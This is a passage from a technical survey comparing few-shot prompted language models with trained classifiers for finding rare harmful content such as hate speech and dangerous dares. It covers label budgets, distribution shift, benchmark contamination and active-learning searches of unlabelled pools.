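- **Embedding similarity.** A model turns each text into an embedding, and the method picks the texts whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the new item's. It can match "dare" with "challenge", which share no letters in the right order for a word search.
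- **Coverage.** The method picks a set of examples that together match as many parts of the item as possible. For a comment that dares people to climb a crane, it might pick one example about dares and another about cranes, where a similarity search could return several near-identical dares.

Bonagiri and colleagues measured coverage with BERTScore, which compares texts token by token:

coverage = sum, over the tokens in the new item, of each token's highest similarity to any token in the demonstration

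Coverage did best overall on the YouTube titles. But on the hate speech posts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.4% with all three methods, and GPT-3.5 did worst with coverage, at 90.9% compared with 92.4% for word overlap. Bonagiri and colleagues did not compare these methods with random selection.

Zhang and colleagues compared random demonstrations with ones chosen by word overlap or embedding similarity. Averaged over the three separate tasks, Llama's best F1 scores were 96.7% with random demonstrations, 96.5% with word overlap and 97.0% with embedding similarity, when the last two included equal numbers from each class. On the combined "harmful" category, similar demonstrations helped in short prompts, but random ones were better in long prompts. Llama's best score on that category was 91.8% with random demonstrations and 86.3% with similar ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest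 that variety matters more than similarity once there are enough examples.

The two studies had different results on whether to balance the classes among the prompt examples. Llama did poorly on spam and toxicity when Zhang and colleagues chose examples by similarity alone, without balancing the labels. On the YouTube titles, however, forcing an even mix generally worked less well than leaving the mix to the selection method. Putting the most similar example last helped the GPT models but not Mistral or Llama.

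The method of choosing demonstrations also matters little on ordinary topics. Pantelidis, Randl and Henriksson (2025), in *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning*, used two demonstrations per class to sort news articles, encyclopedia entries and questions, and got largely comparable results with word overlap and embedding similarity.

Careful selection of demonstrations is difficult for a rare category because there are few positives to choose from. A team with 20 known positives would have to collect hundreds more before a similarity search could find a good match for each new comment. Random or hand-picked demonstrations are the realistic choice at the start, although results can vary from one set to another.

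### Classifiers that learn from few labels

Fine-tuning no longer requires thousands of labels. SetFit, introduced in 2022, uses labelled examples to fine-tune a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into an embedding. Fine-tuning moves the embeddings of texts with different labels apart. SetFit then trains a simple classifier on the embeddings, without using a prompt. Bates and Gurevych (2024), in *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor*, added a step to SetFit called LaGoNN, which finds the closest labelled example to each text and appends that example's label and distance to the text before classifying it.

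These classifiers are fast. LaGoNN took 63 seconds on one graphics processor to train on 1,000 examples and classify 51,000 texts. At that pace it would classify the pool of one million comments in about 20 minutes.

Bates and Gurevych also varied the share of positives in the training data, so their experiment is unusually relevant to rare categories. They trained several classifiers on 100 to 1,000 labels and measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The table shows the best result from any method they tried, including SetFit, LaGoNN and ordinary fine-tuning.

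| Training labels | Positives among them | Toxic comments | Insincere questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 2% positive | 2 | 13.1 | 30.7 |
| 1,000, 2% positive | 20 | 33.8 | 45.3 |
| 100, half positive | 50 | 40.4 | 49.3 |
| 1,000, half positive | 500 | 54.1 | 59.6 |

On both datasets, 100 labels with 50 positives were more useful than 1,000 labels with 20. A claim that a classifier needs "100 labels" therefore means little without the number of positives. When positives are rare, a few-shot prompt can find examples for training a small classifier, so the two work well in sequence.

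SetFit can gain little from extra labels if its encoder is fine-tuned on all of them. When Bates and Gurevych did this on balanced sets of toxic comments, average precision rose only from 35.7 with 100 labels to 37.4 with 1,000. When they stopped fine-tuning the encoder after 400 labels and retrained only the simple classifier, average precision reached 53.9. They did not test fewer than 100 labels or compare these classifiers with a prompted language model.

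Reinforcement learning is another way to train on few labels, here with a large model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests it at Meta on three tasks built from production data. The model reads a policy and an item, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. It makes several attempts at each item, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Rewarding only correct verdicts led the model to cut its reasoning from about 250 words to fewer than 50, so the researchers also rewarded the length, format and quality of the reasoning.

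Models that Liu and colleagues trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned the usual way, by imitating tens of thousands of labelled answers. In the most extreme result, described by the trade publication PPC Land, the researchers started with 677 examples and kept the 61 on which the model's repeated answers disagreed. Training on those 61 did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the full data. Finding disagreements doesn't require labels, so in principle a team could find such items first and have experts label only those.

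The saving could be large, because expert labels are slow to produce. Liu and colleagues report that Meta's policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. But the result compares two ways of training a model, so it doesn't show how well the same model would have performed with a few demonstrations and no training.

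Liu and colleagues also found a problem with searches that use any model that reasons before it answers. The written reasoning usually settles the verdict, so the probability of "Yes" tends to be close to 0 or 1, which makes it poor for ranking items or setting a threshold. They address this by generating several lines of reasoning for the same item and averaging the probabilities, which multiplies the computation needed. According to PPC Land, the benefit levelled off after four lines of reasoning.

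### When training overtakes prompting

Few studies add labels step by step until a trained model outperforms a prompted one. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) does this, comparing a trained DeBERTa, a small language model similar to BERT, with Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. Jev takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. It was given no demonstrations, so the results are for zero-shot use, and a few-shot prompt might stay ahead of the trained model until more labels are added.

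| Task | Labels DeBERTa needed to overtake Jev |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100–250 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (HWU64) | 2,500–5,000 |
| Requests to a digital assistant (CLINC150) | no clear lead even with the full training set |

A larger open model, Qwen3.5-4B, needed fewer labels. After light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, it beat Jev on two of the five datasets with at most 100 labels and on all five with at most 2,500, though only barely on CLINC150.

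Trained models overtook prompting earliest on hate speech, the only harmful category in the study. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) suggests a reason. It replaced the trained models in 24 published papers with models like Jev, and a prompt alone was good enough on about a quarter of the test sets. Where the prompt fell short, the most common reason was that the label's name didn't convey a convention the annotators had followed. For example, annotators may have a convention for whether a slur used jokingly between friends counts as hate speech. A model can learn such a convention from labelled examples or from a better definition.

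The same study then used 500 labels to improve the wording of the questions and calibrate the scores, without training the model. This closed most of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning a small encoder on the same labels. Light fine-tuning of a large open model closed almost all of it. A team with a few hundred labels can therefore use them to improve the prompt before it tries training a model.

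Combining a trained classifier with a prompted language model can also work best. Pantelidis and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier to narrow down the possible topics of a text and had a language model choose among those that remained. On news articles, this beat prompting alone once there were more than about 500 labels. With fewer labels, prompting a 70-billion-parameter model with similar demonstrations was slightly better.

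None of these numbers is a general threshold for harmful content. The hate speech result comes from one dataset, and on the toxicity data used by Zhang and colleagues, BERT trained on 4,000 labels still did not outperform Llama. The experiments also used datasets in which the categories were common, so the label counts don't include the work of finding rare positives.

### First drafts and later refinement

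The number of labels measures effort only indirectly, but a user study measured time directly. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Each person had 15 minutes with each of three tools. One trained a classifier on comments the person labelled, using active learning to choose which comments to label next. Another applied keyword rules, and the third passed the person's written instructions, with optional examples, to GPT-4. Before building the filters, each person labelled 100 comments as "keep" or "remove" to serve as test data.

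Prompting produced the best first version. After five minutes, its average F1 was about 16 percentage points higher than either alternative's. People reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average. Almost all of the advantage came from recall, because a general description catches comments that a list of keywords misses. In the final versions, precision and accuracy did not differ significantly from those of the other tools.

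Refining prompts was much less successful. Recall rose more slowly after the first five minutes and then levelled off, while precision dipped slightly. By the end, prompting's lead in F1 had narrowed to 14 points over labelling and 11 over rules. People tended to add new categories of unwanted comments, which they found easier than making existing instructions more exact. One participant could not get the model to distinguish threats from comments that merely used the words "shoot" or "kill".

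Many participants ended up adding misclassified comments to their prompts as examples, and four added more than five. Sometimes the model still misclassified a comment after it had been added. Other participants listed banned words, as they would for a rule. Labelling was less frustrating and suited people who could recognise what they disliked but couldn't describe it.

The study favours prompting in that the 15 minutes did not include time spent waiting for the model. Its task was also easier than searching for rare content. Wang and colleagues used Perspective to select 800 comments, about half of them toxic, and participants marked on average 35 of their 100 test comments for removal. Someone writing a prompt for a rare category would seldom see a positive example on the screen, so they would have even less to guide them in refining the prompt.

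### Counting all the labels

The number of labels that a study reports as sufficient usually leaves out those that made the result possible.

| Experiment | Labels in the prompt or used for training | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bonagiri and colleagues, YouTube | 8–14 per prompt | a labelled collection to choose them from, and the test videos |
| Zhang and colleagues, toxicity | 64–128 per prompt | the rest of a 4,000-label training set, if chosen by similarity, and 1,000 for testing |
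| Zhang and colleagues, Mastodon | 48 per prompt | the rest of 1,000 labelled posts, and 3,000 for testing |
| Wang and colleagues | any examples that users added | 100 per person for testing |
| Liu and colleagues, smallest set | 61 | the rest of the 677, a validation set for the threshold, and test data |
| *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* | 500 | a validation set |

In the Mastodon experiment, the prompt contained about 1% of the 4,000 posts that people had labelled. A team doesn't need as large a test set as a researcher does, but it still needs labels to choose a prompt, set a threshold and measure how well the filter works. The number of labels it needs depends on what it will do with the text the filter selects.

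Searching for positives takes the fewest labels. If reviewers have time for 1,000 comments, they can read the 1,000 with the highest scores, so they don't need labels to set a threshold. To choose between two prompts, the team can label the top 200 comments from each and keep the prompt that found more positives. All of these labels can also be used as training data.

Automatic removal takes many more labels, because the team needs to know the error rates before it acts. If the estimated recall is 80%, its standard error is four percentage points even with 100 positives, and about seven with the 35 in a typical test set from Wang and colleagues. Those positives can't all come from comments the filter flagged, so the team must also label a large sample of unflagged comments to estimate recall.

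## Benchmark experiments on new domains and new kinds of harm

A prompted language model usually loses less accuracy on unfamiliar text than a smaller classifier trained on another dataset, and it is often somewhat more accurate on that text. Much of this advantage may come from the size of the prompted models. In most experiments that compared prompting and training the same model, training on related harms gave better results than prompting, even on datasets left out of the training.

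### Four kinds of distribution shift

| What changes | In the search for dangerous dares | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Platform or style | short comments give way to long forum posts | news comments give way to tweets |
| Target or topic | roof jumps give way to riding on trains | hate against women gives way to hate against people who refuse masks |
| Period | teenagers invent new slang for the same stunts | a pandemic produces new insults |
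| Definition | the rules now also ban boasts about past stunts | one dataset counts insults to a group as "targeted", another only insults to a person |

The texts differ across platforms, topics and periods. A new definition of harm can change the correct answer even when the text is the same. For example, if the rules began to ban boasts, the answer for the shopping trolley comment in the sample prompt would change from "No" to "Yes".

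Experiments rarely isolate one kind of shift. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) tries to separate changes of source from changes of class. For a change of source, it pairs toxic posts from Twitter with toxic comments from Jigsaw, a widely used public collection. But different people labelled the two collections, so their definitions of "toxic" may also differ.

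### Shortcuts in trained and prompted models

A classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training data. If most training comments that mention a roof are dares, the classifier may treat "roof" as a sign of danger and flag a builder's advert. Testing on comments from the same dataset won't reveal this shortcut, because the pattern still holds there.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, looked for such shortcuts in hate speech detectors. They had six language models write texts about 34 identity groups, labelled 7,838 of the texts by hand and ran eight trained detectors on them. For three of the detectors, they also replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured how the score changed. The word "gay" had the most influence on all three, and the names of other groups also ranked high, although such names often appear in friendly texts as well as hateful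 ones.

Swearing caused more visible errors. Google's Perspective had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) of 0.88 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.62 on text from GPT-4. OpenAI's Moderation fell from 0.91 to 0.66, while TweetHate, a detector trained on several collections of tweets, only fell from 0.84 to 0.82. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective wrongly flagged about 54% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 19% of GPT-3.5's.

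Unfamiliar text isn't always harder for detectors to classify. All eight detectors did better on the machine-written texts as a whole than on a set of human posts, although most had been trained on human posts. Shen and colleagues did not test a prompted detector, so their results don't show whether prompting would have avoided the errors.

A prompted model hasn't been fitted to one labelled dataset, but its earlier training may have biased it in other ways. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which language models gave too much weight to sensitive groups and labelled harmless speech as hate. Safety training can also make a model refuse to discuss hateful text. Demonstrations could add shortcuts too. For example, if every positive demonstration is short, the model might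 treat shortness as a sign of harm.

### How to measure the loss

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) compares two measures of the damage from a shift. Suppose a model learns from dataset A and is then tested on dataset B:

source drop = score on A − score on B

target drop = score on B of a model trained on B − score on B of the model trained on A

The source drop mixes the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty between the datasets. If B is harder, the score falls even when the model has learned everything it could from A. The target drop keeps the test set fixed and measures how much performance the model loses by training on A instead of B.

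Results from Cheremetiev and colleagues show how far the two measures can differ. They fine-tuned NV-Embed, a text embedding model with 7 billion parameters, to detect implicit hate, which relies on hints, sarcasm or coded words. In the table, the first column of scores comes from training on the Implicit Hate Corpus, a set of tweets from accounts of US extremist groups. The next column comes from training on the dataset used for the test.

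| Test set | Trained on Implicit Hate Corpus | Trained on the test set's own source | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 81.2 | 81.2 | – | – |
| SBIC (posts from Reddit and Twitter) | 77.0 | 87.0 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| DynaHate (texts people wrote to fool a classifier) | 72.6 | 90.4 | 8.6 | 17.8 |
| ToxiGen (machine-written statements about minorities) | 84.8 | 86.7 | −3.6 | 1.9 |

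The model's macro F1 was higher on ToxiGen than on its own dataset, but training on ToxiGen would still have added 1.9 points. E5, a smaller embedding model, scored 28 points lower on the Implicit Hate Corpus than on SBIC, the dataset it was trained on. The target drop, which is the gap to the same model trained on the test dataset, was 21 points, so about seven points of the fall reflect a harder test set.

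The results also show that fine-tuned classifiers can score almost the same on the original dataset, the Implicit Hate Corpus, but differ greatly on new text. The best earlier method based on RoBERTa, a small language model similar to BERT, scored 80.6 on that dataset, a difference of 0.6 points from NV-Embed. On the other three datasets, NV-Embed led it by 13 to 23 points.

Cheremetiev and colleagues found that fine-tuning NV-Embed gave scores four to eight points higher on the three new datasets than leaving it unchanged and training only a small classifier on top. They did not compare any of these models with a few-shot prompted language model.

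### Large prompted models and smaller trained ones

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* makes that comparison across seven language tasks and more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 fine-tuned models and a group of few-shot models. Both types did worse on new domains. The fine-tuned models did best on their own domain, but the few-shot models often beat them on new ones. The study also found that a harder test domain often explains a large source drop, although it explained only about a quarter of E5's.

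For toxic text, the most direct comparison uses BOSS. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a more challenging benchmark for text unlike the training data, with five language tasks. On the toxicity task, models learn from Civil Comments, a set of public comments from the platform of that name. They are then tested on three other sets: AdvCivil (comments altered to fool a classifier), tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus, and ToxiGen. The table shows the accuracy of the models that BOSS's creators tested in 2023.

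| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen | Mean of the three new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (3 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 86% | 61% | 63% | 71% | 65% |
| text-davinci-003, no demonstrations | 74% | 69% | 61% | 69% | 66% |
| text-davinci-003, demonstrations from Civil Comments | 78% | 66% | 62% | 77% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no demonstrations | 76% | 81% | 53% | 73% | 69% |
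| GPT-3.5 Turbo, demonstrations from Civil Comments | 60% | 81% | 55% | 76% | 70% |
| LLaMA 7B, demonstrations from Civil Comments | 90% | 20% | 64% | 60% | 48% |

The two OpenAI models lost much less accuracy than T5. GPT-3.5 with demonstrations gained 10 points on the new sets, but only because it had done badly on Civil Comments. Final accuracy is the more useful comparison, and by that measure the OpenAI models led T5 by one to six points on average, although T5 was slightly ahead on implicit hate.

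Even this comparison depends on how many texts in each set are toxic. LLaMA scored 90% on Civil Comments and 20% on AdvCivil, while T0, an older model, scored 11% and 81%. The two models' scores on each set add up to about 100%, probably because LLaMA labelled nearly everything harmless and T0 labelled nearly everything toxic. If so, about 10% of the Civil Comments test set is toxic, compared with about 80% of AdvCivil.

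With those shares, a classifier with a recall of 53% and a false-positive rate of 10% on both sets would score 86% on Civil Comments and 61% on AdvCivil. T5 got these scores, so its 25-point drop could come entirely from AdvCivil's larger share of toxic text. The same calculation gives GPT-3.5, without demonstrations, a recall of 82% and a false-positive rate of 25%. In a search for a rare category, that category's share would then be about five times as high in the text T5 selects as in the whole collection, but only about three times as high in the text GPT-3.5 selects, even though GPT-3.5 scored higher on AdvCivil.

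The error rates probably did change between the two sets, since AdvCivil's texts were altered to cause mistakes, but the size of the change can't be calculated from the accuracies alone. The BOSS paper reports that models with higher accuracy on Civil Comments tended to have lower accuracy on AdvCivil, and suggests that those models relied more on shortcuts. The same pattern would appear if those models were more likely to answer "harmless".

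The choice of test sets may also have favoured prompting. For BOSS's sentiment task, new datasets were preferred if a T5 model trained on the source data did badly on them. If the toxicity sets were chosen in the same way, they were selected partly for being hard for a fine-tuned T5.

### The same model, prompted and trained

BOSS compares a trained T5 with prompted models, most of which are much larger, so those comparisons can't separate the effect of prompting from the effect of size. It also tests a prompted T5 of the same size. Without training, this model averaged 54% on the three new toxicity sets, 11 points less than after training on Civil Comments. Adding demonstrations to the prompt made no difference. T5 is a weak model to prompt, but training also did better in two experiments with more capable models.

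Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, studied what to do when a platform adopts a new rule and has only five examples of violations. They fine-tuned Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM on Wikipedia comments, using four of five labels (toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate). They then gave it five random examples of the remaining label, repeating this for each label.

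The paper's own method first finds the 100 comments labelled under the old rules that most resemble the five new examples. It then applies prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains about 50,000 numbers that go in front of the input. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the five labels. AUC is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so guessing gives 0.5.

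| Method | Examples used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM fine-tuned on the other four labels | none of the new label | 0.73 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 5 | 0.75 |
| Prompt tuning | 5 | 0.77 |
| Low-rank adapters (a small set of added weights) | 5 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 5 + 100 similar old ones | 0.82 |
| Prompt tuning | 5 + 100 similar old ones | 0.89–0.90 |

In a second task, where models judged whether an action was morally acceptable, demonstrations raised average F1 only from 23% to 24%, while the best version of Balashankar and colleagues' method reached 37%. Replacing the 100 similar examples with random ones removed nearly all the benefit.

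Five examples were enough only because PaLM had already been trained on many labels for other rules. The new rules also overlapped with the earlier ones. "Toxic" and "obscene" have a correlation of 0.68, so a model trained to detect one can already detect much of the other. The five examples were picked at random, whereas a team might choose clearer ones. Balashankar and colleagues argue that random examples are realistic, because platforms find new kinds of harm through incidents and can't choose which ones turn up.

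In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) combined 36 English hate speech datasets into about 650,000 training examples and used these to train HIPPO, a version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers questions about a text. To test it on unfamiliar data, they trained nine more versions, each with a different one of the nine test datasets left out of training.

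HIPPO's average score over 17 tasks was 70.3. It fell to 56.4 without training data from the test dataset, while the same Qwen3 model with a zero-shot prompt scored 50.4. So about 14 of the 20 points gained from training depended on having labels from the test dataset. The tasks include rewriting toxic sentences and sorting hate into types. The table shows macro F1 for the five tasks that only involve deciding whether a text is harmful, which are closer to what a filter does.

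| Dataset | Qwen3, zero-shot | Trained without this dataset | Trained on all datasets | GPT-5 mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18 (misogyny) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 70.9 |
| EDOS (sexism) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 73.0 |
| HASOC19 (hate and offence) | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 | 72.7 |
| HatEval19 (hate) | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 66.8 |
| OffensEval20 (offence) | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 89.7 |
| Average | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 74.6 |

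Training Qwen3 on the other datasets raised its average by about six points, but prompting GPT-5 mini did slightly better. For a team with no labels of its own, switching to a more capable model helped about as much as training a small one on hundreds of thousands of labels collected elsewhere. When the training data also included the dataset being tested, Qwen3 beat GPT-5 mini by almost four points.

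These results are weaker evidence about few-shot prompts. Edman and colleagues published no few-shot scores because, they report, they couldn't write a few-shot prompt that matched the zero-shot one. Their zero-shot prompts gave only the category's name, because the guidelines for many datasets aren't public. A full definition might have narrowed the gap. They also say that small classifiers such as BERT can't generalise like HIPPO, but they compared them only on datasets that both had been trained on.

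The advantage of training did not extend to classification tasks in other languages, where HIPPO, trained only on English, did worse than the untrained Qwen3. A version trained on just 1,000 examples from each dataset largely avoided this loss. More training on a narrow range of text can therefore make a model worse, as Brown and colleagues warned when they introduced few-shot prompting.

Pooling datasets doesn't remove the problem either. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained RoBERTa on several benchmarks together. On a benchmark left out of training, the model still did far worse than a detector trained on that benchmark.

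### Demonstrations borrowed from other datasets

A team with no examples of its own can fill the prompt with examples labelled for another purpose. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this in 2022 with Megatron models of 1.3, 8.3 and 22 billion parameters. The models classified tweets about the #MeToo movement using examples from two existing datasets, SBIC (34,000 training posts) and HASOC (6,000).

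For each tweet, the method searched the borrowed examples and any labelled #MeToo tweets for the 32 with the most similar wording. The prompt included the original definitions of the borrowed labels, which could in principle help the model relate those labels to the new one. The ranges in the table cover six kinds of borrowed label, such as "lewd" or "offensive".

| Target | Model | AUC with 100 labelled #MeToo tweets | AUC with borrowed examples added |
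|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 1.3 billion | 0.54 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Sexually explicit | 22 billion | 0.58 | 0.61–0.70 |
| Toxicity | 1.3 billion | 0.52 | 0.51–0.57 |
| Toxicity | 22 billion | 0.61 | 0.57–0.59 |

Borrowed examples consistently helped with sexually explicit tweets but made the largest model worse on toxic tweets. Kocielnik and colleagues found that borrowing helped most where the model had initially performed worst. How closely the old and new labels matched mattered little. For the largest model, SBIC's "lewd" label was one of the least useful for finding sexually explicit tweets, while HASOC's label for hateful, offensive or profane posts was the most useful.

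Even the best AUC, 0.70, means that a random harmless tweet outranked a random positive one 30% of the time, which is too often when searching for rare positives. More labels did not solve the problem. Without borrowed examples, 2,000 labelled tweets raised the AUC for sexually explicit content only from 0.54 to 0.57. The labels for the #MeToo tweets also came from Perspective, so the scores measure agreement with Google's classifier. These models are far behind current ones, and the experiment is mainly useful as an early warning that demonstrations from another source can worsen results.

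Demonstrations from the same source as the test content do not always work better. In the BOSS tests, text-davinci-003 classified 77% of ToxiGen correctly with demonstrations from Civil Comments and 75% with demonstrations from ToxiGen. GPT-3.5 showed the same small difference. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, demonstrations from Mastodon helped only when each included a reason for its label.

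A prompt can also overfit the dataset used to develop it, because people can choose wording and demonstrations that happen to suit that dataset even when the model's weights stay fixed. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), which reuses BOSS's toxicity sets, optimises a prompt for Falcon on Civil Comments, the same dataset on which it fine-tunes BERT and T5.

A description of a category may transfer to a new domain more easily than a few examples. *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2023) trained RoBERTa on short texts related to the meaning of each label, not drawn from any particular domain. In three of four tests on a new domain, this beat training on 10 examples per label from another domain, and in two it beat training on 100. The tasks were topic and sentiment classification, whose labels are more familiar than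 most rules about harm.

### New events and new insults

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people coined insults such as "maskhole", which no earlier dataset could have contained. For *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected tweets about the pandemic, the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine. They labelled 4,000 of these tweets, 41% of them as hateful.

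Four commercial tools found between 15% and 31% of the hateful tweets, with F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.38. Perspective had the highest F1 score, with a precision of 49% and a recall of 31%. If the test used all 4,000 labelled tweets, these figures imply that Perspective flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. In a pool where such hate was rare, the tweets it flagged would contain only about 1.4 times as much hate as a random sample of the same size.

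Vishwamitra and colleagues built a zero-shot filter called HateGuard that can be updated without labelled training data. Moderators collect a few tweets at the start of a new wave of hate. Software extracts likely targets and insults from these tweets and adds any new ones to the prompt. The prompt then asks the model, in sequence, whether a tweet mentions a person or group, whether it contains insulting words, whether those words are aimed at the person or group, and whether they incite hate.

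The reported gain over existing models ranges from 10.59% to 88%, depending on the comparison. Speed may be the larger benefit. Vishwamitra and colleagues estimate that collecting data, training annotators and building a conventional classifier takes about six months. Hateful hashtags aimed at Asian people peaked in February and March 2020, within weeks of the first screening of travellers from China, so a classifier started when screening began would have been finished after the peak.

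Part of the gain comes from defining hate differently. HateGuard's prompt lists people who oppose masks or vaccines, and people who support them, among the identities that hate can target. Perspective's definition covers attacks on people because of their identity, but its developers may never have meant "identity" to include views on masks. A classifier can do badly on such tweets because the insults are new, because its definition excludes the target, or for both reasons.

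### Labels that follow different definitions

The meaning of a label nearly always changes from one dataset to another. Cheremetiev and colleagues had to convert four labelling schemes into one binary label, hate or no hate. In SBIC, a post counts as hate if its combined offensiveness score is at least 0.5. In ToxiGen, a person's toxicity score and a model's must add up to more than 5.5. From the Implicit Hate Corpus, they kept implicit hate and left out explicit hate. A classifier built for one of these datasets may score lower on another because it correctly applies its original definition.

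Three of Edman and colleagues' tasks were to decide whether hateful or offensive text had a specific target. On all three, the model trained without the test dataset did worse than the untrained model. In HatEval19, only an individual counts as a target, while HASOC19 also includes groups. Targeted examples make up 51% of HatEval19's training data and 85% of HASOC19's. On the HatEval19 task that includes this question, the average score was 29.3 without HatEval19's training data and 80.0 with it.

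Training on a dataset's own labels therefore helps partly because the model learns the dataset's conventions, which a prompt can supply if someone has written them down. Trained classifiers can also use written guidelines, but Edman and colleagues warn that if every example from a dataset comes with the same guidelines, the model may learn to recognise the dataset by its guidelines instead of applying them.

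### Test sets that models may have seen

All these comparisons assume that the test data are new to the model. For public datasets, people outside the company that trained the model usually can't check this. The BOSS paper acknowledges that it doesn't establish which of its datasets were new to the large models it tested, and that earlier exposure may have inflated their scores. It regards a shift in time as the only kind of shift that could be confirmed, which requires test data released after the model's training data was collected.

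Edman and colleagues consider it highly likely that models have already read the test texts in datasets drawn from public social media. Having read the labels too would be much more damaging, because a model could then repeat the answer. They are confident that this did not happen with one of their test sets, ParaDetox, because its organisers never released it freely. But ParaDetox tests how well models rewrite toxic sentences rather than how well they find them.

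Contamination can also inflate the scores of trained classifiers. Cheremetiev and colleagues checked the published training details of the embedding models they used and found no mention of the four hate datasets. This makes contamination in the final stages of training less likely, but NV-Embed is built on Mistral 7B, whose earlier training could still have included copies of the datasets from the web.

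Replacing one public test set with another may teach researchers little. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) argues that some popular pairs of training and test sets are unlikely to reveal much more about performance on new domains. The benchmarks in this section also consist mainly of short posts, unlike the real training documents on which Anthropic has used a prompted filter. Finally, a filter can have a high average score and still miss an entire subgroup of a rare category.

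A team can avoid contamination by testing on comments from its own pool that were written after the model's training cutoff. Such a test also uses the team's own platform, time period and definition of harm.

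## Experiments that search large unlabelled pools

A real search starts with a pool that nobody has labelled, whereas in the benchmark experiments someone had already found the harmful text. In OpenAI's experiment, letting a model choose which items people labelled turned up 10 to 22 times as many harmful items as random sampling did. Newer systems start with a prompted language model and need only a few hundred expert labels. The weak point of these experiments is recall, and most of them can't show how much harmful content their searches missed. In one that could, a standard way of choosing items produced a classifier that recognised almost none of the groups missing from the first examples.

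### OpenAI's search of its own traffic

The 2022 study by Markov and colleagues is a useful comparison, although it used a fine-tuned classifier to choose items for labelling. They prompted GPT-3 only to write synthetic examples for categories with little or no data. People labelled a mixture of high-scoring, uncertain and random items. To keep the mixture varied, the researchers gave a group of similar traffic only 10 times the weight of a group one-hundredth its size.

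The experiment began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and ran for three rounds. In each round the latest model scored 500,000 items from OpenAI's traffic, people labelled about 2,000 of them, and the researchers retrained the model on the enlarged labelled set. A parallel run followed the same steps with 2,000 random items per round.

| Category | Share of random items | Share of chosen items | Enrichment | Labels per positive |
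|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 | 41 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 | 16 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 | 10 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 | 54 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 | 149 |

About 40% of the chosen items broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats had the highest enrichment, but people still had to label about 150 chosen items to find each one. At these rates, three rounds would produce about 40 hateful threats, compared with two from random sampling. Two is too few to estimate the enrichment reliably. If hateful threats made up 0.017% of the traffic, as they did in another sample of user prompts, the enrichment would be about 39-fold.

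A search with high enrichment can also miss most of the harm. At a base rate of 0.03%, each batch of 500,000 items would contain about 150 hateful threats, and the 2,000 labelled items would include about 13 of them. That may be enough for a training set, but not for a team that wants to remove every threat.

Labels from real traffic were far more useful than synthetic text. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples had an average precision of 0.063 on self-harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this only to 0.086, but adding 60,000 labelled items from OpenAI's traffic to the public and synthetic data raised it to 0.621. Without labels from that traffic, a training method that makes public and production texts harder for the model to tell apart raised average precision with the public examples to 0.281.

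Adding more synthetic text didn't always help. When Markov and colleagues added a set of unchecked GPT-3 examples twice the size of their labelled training set, the model got worse.

### Google's search for disagreements

Google Ads has built a search around a prompted model. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how it looks for clickbait and other unsafe adverts:

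1. A language model with a zero-shot or few-shot prompt labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign. Fewer than 1% are clickbait, and at this stage the model misses much of it.
2. Software sorts the ads labelled clickbait into clusters of similar ads, and separately does the same with the ads labelled benign.
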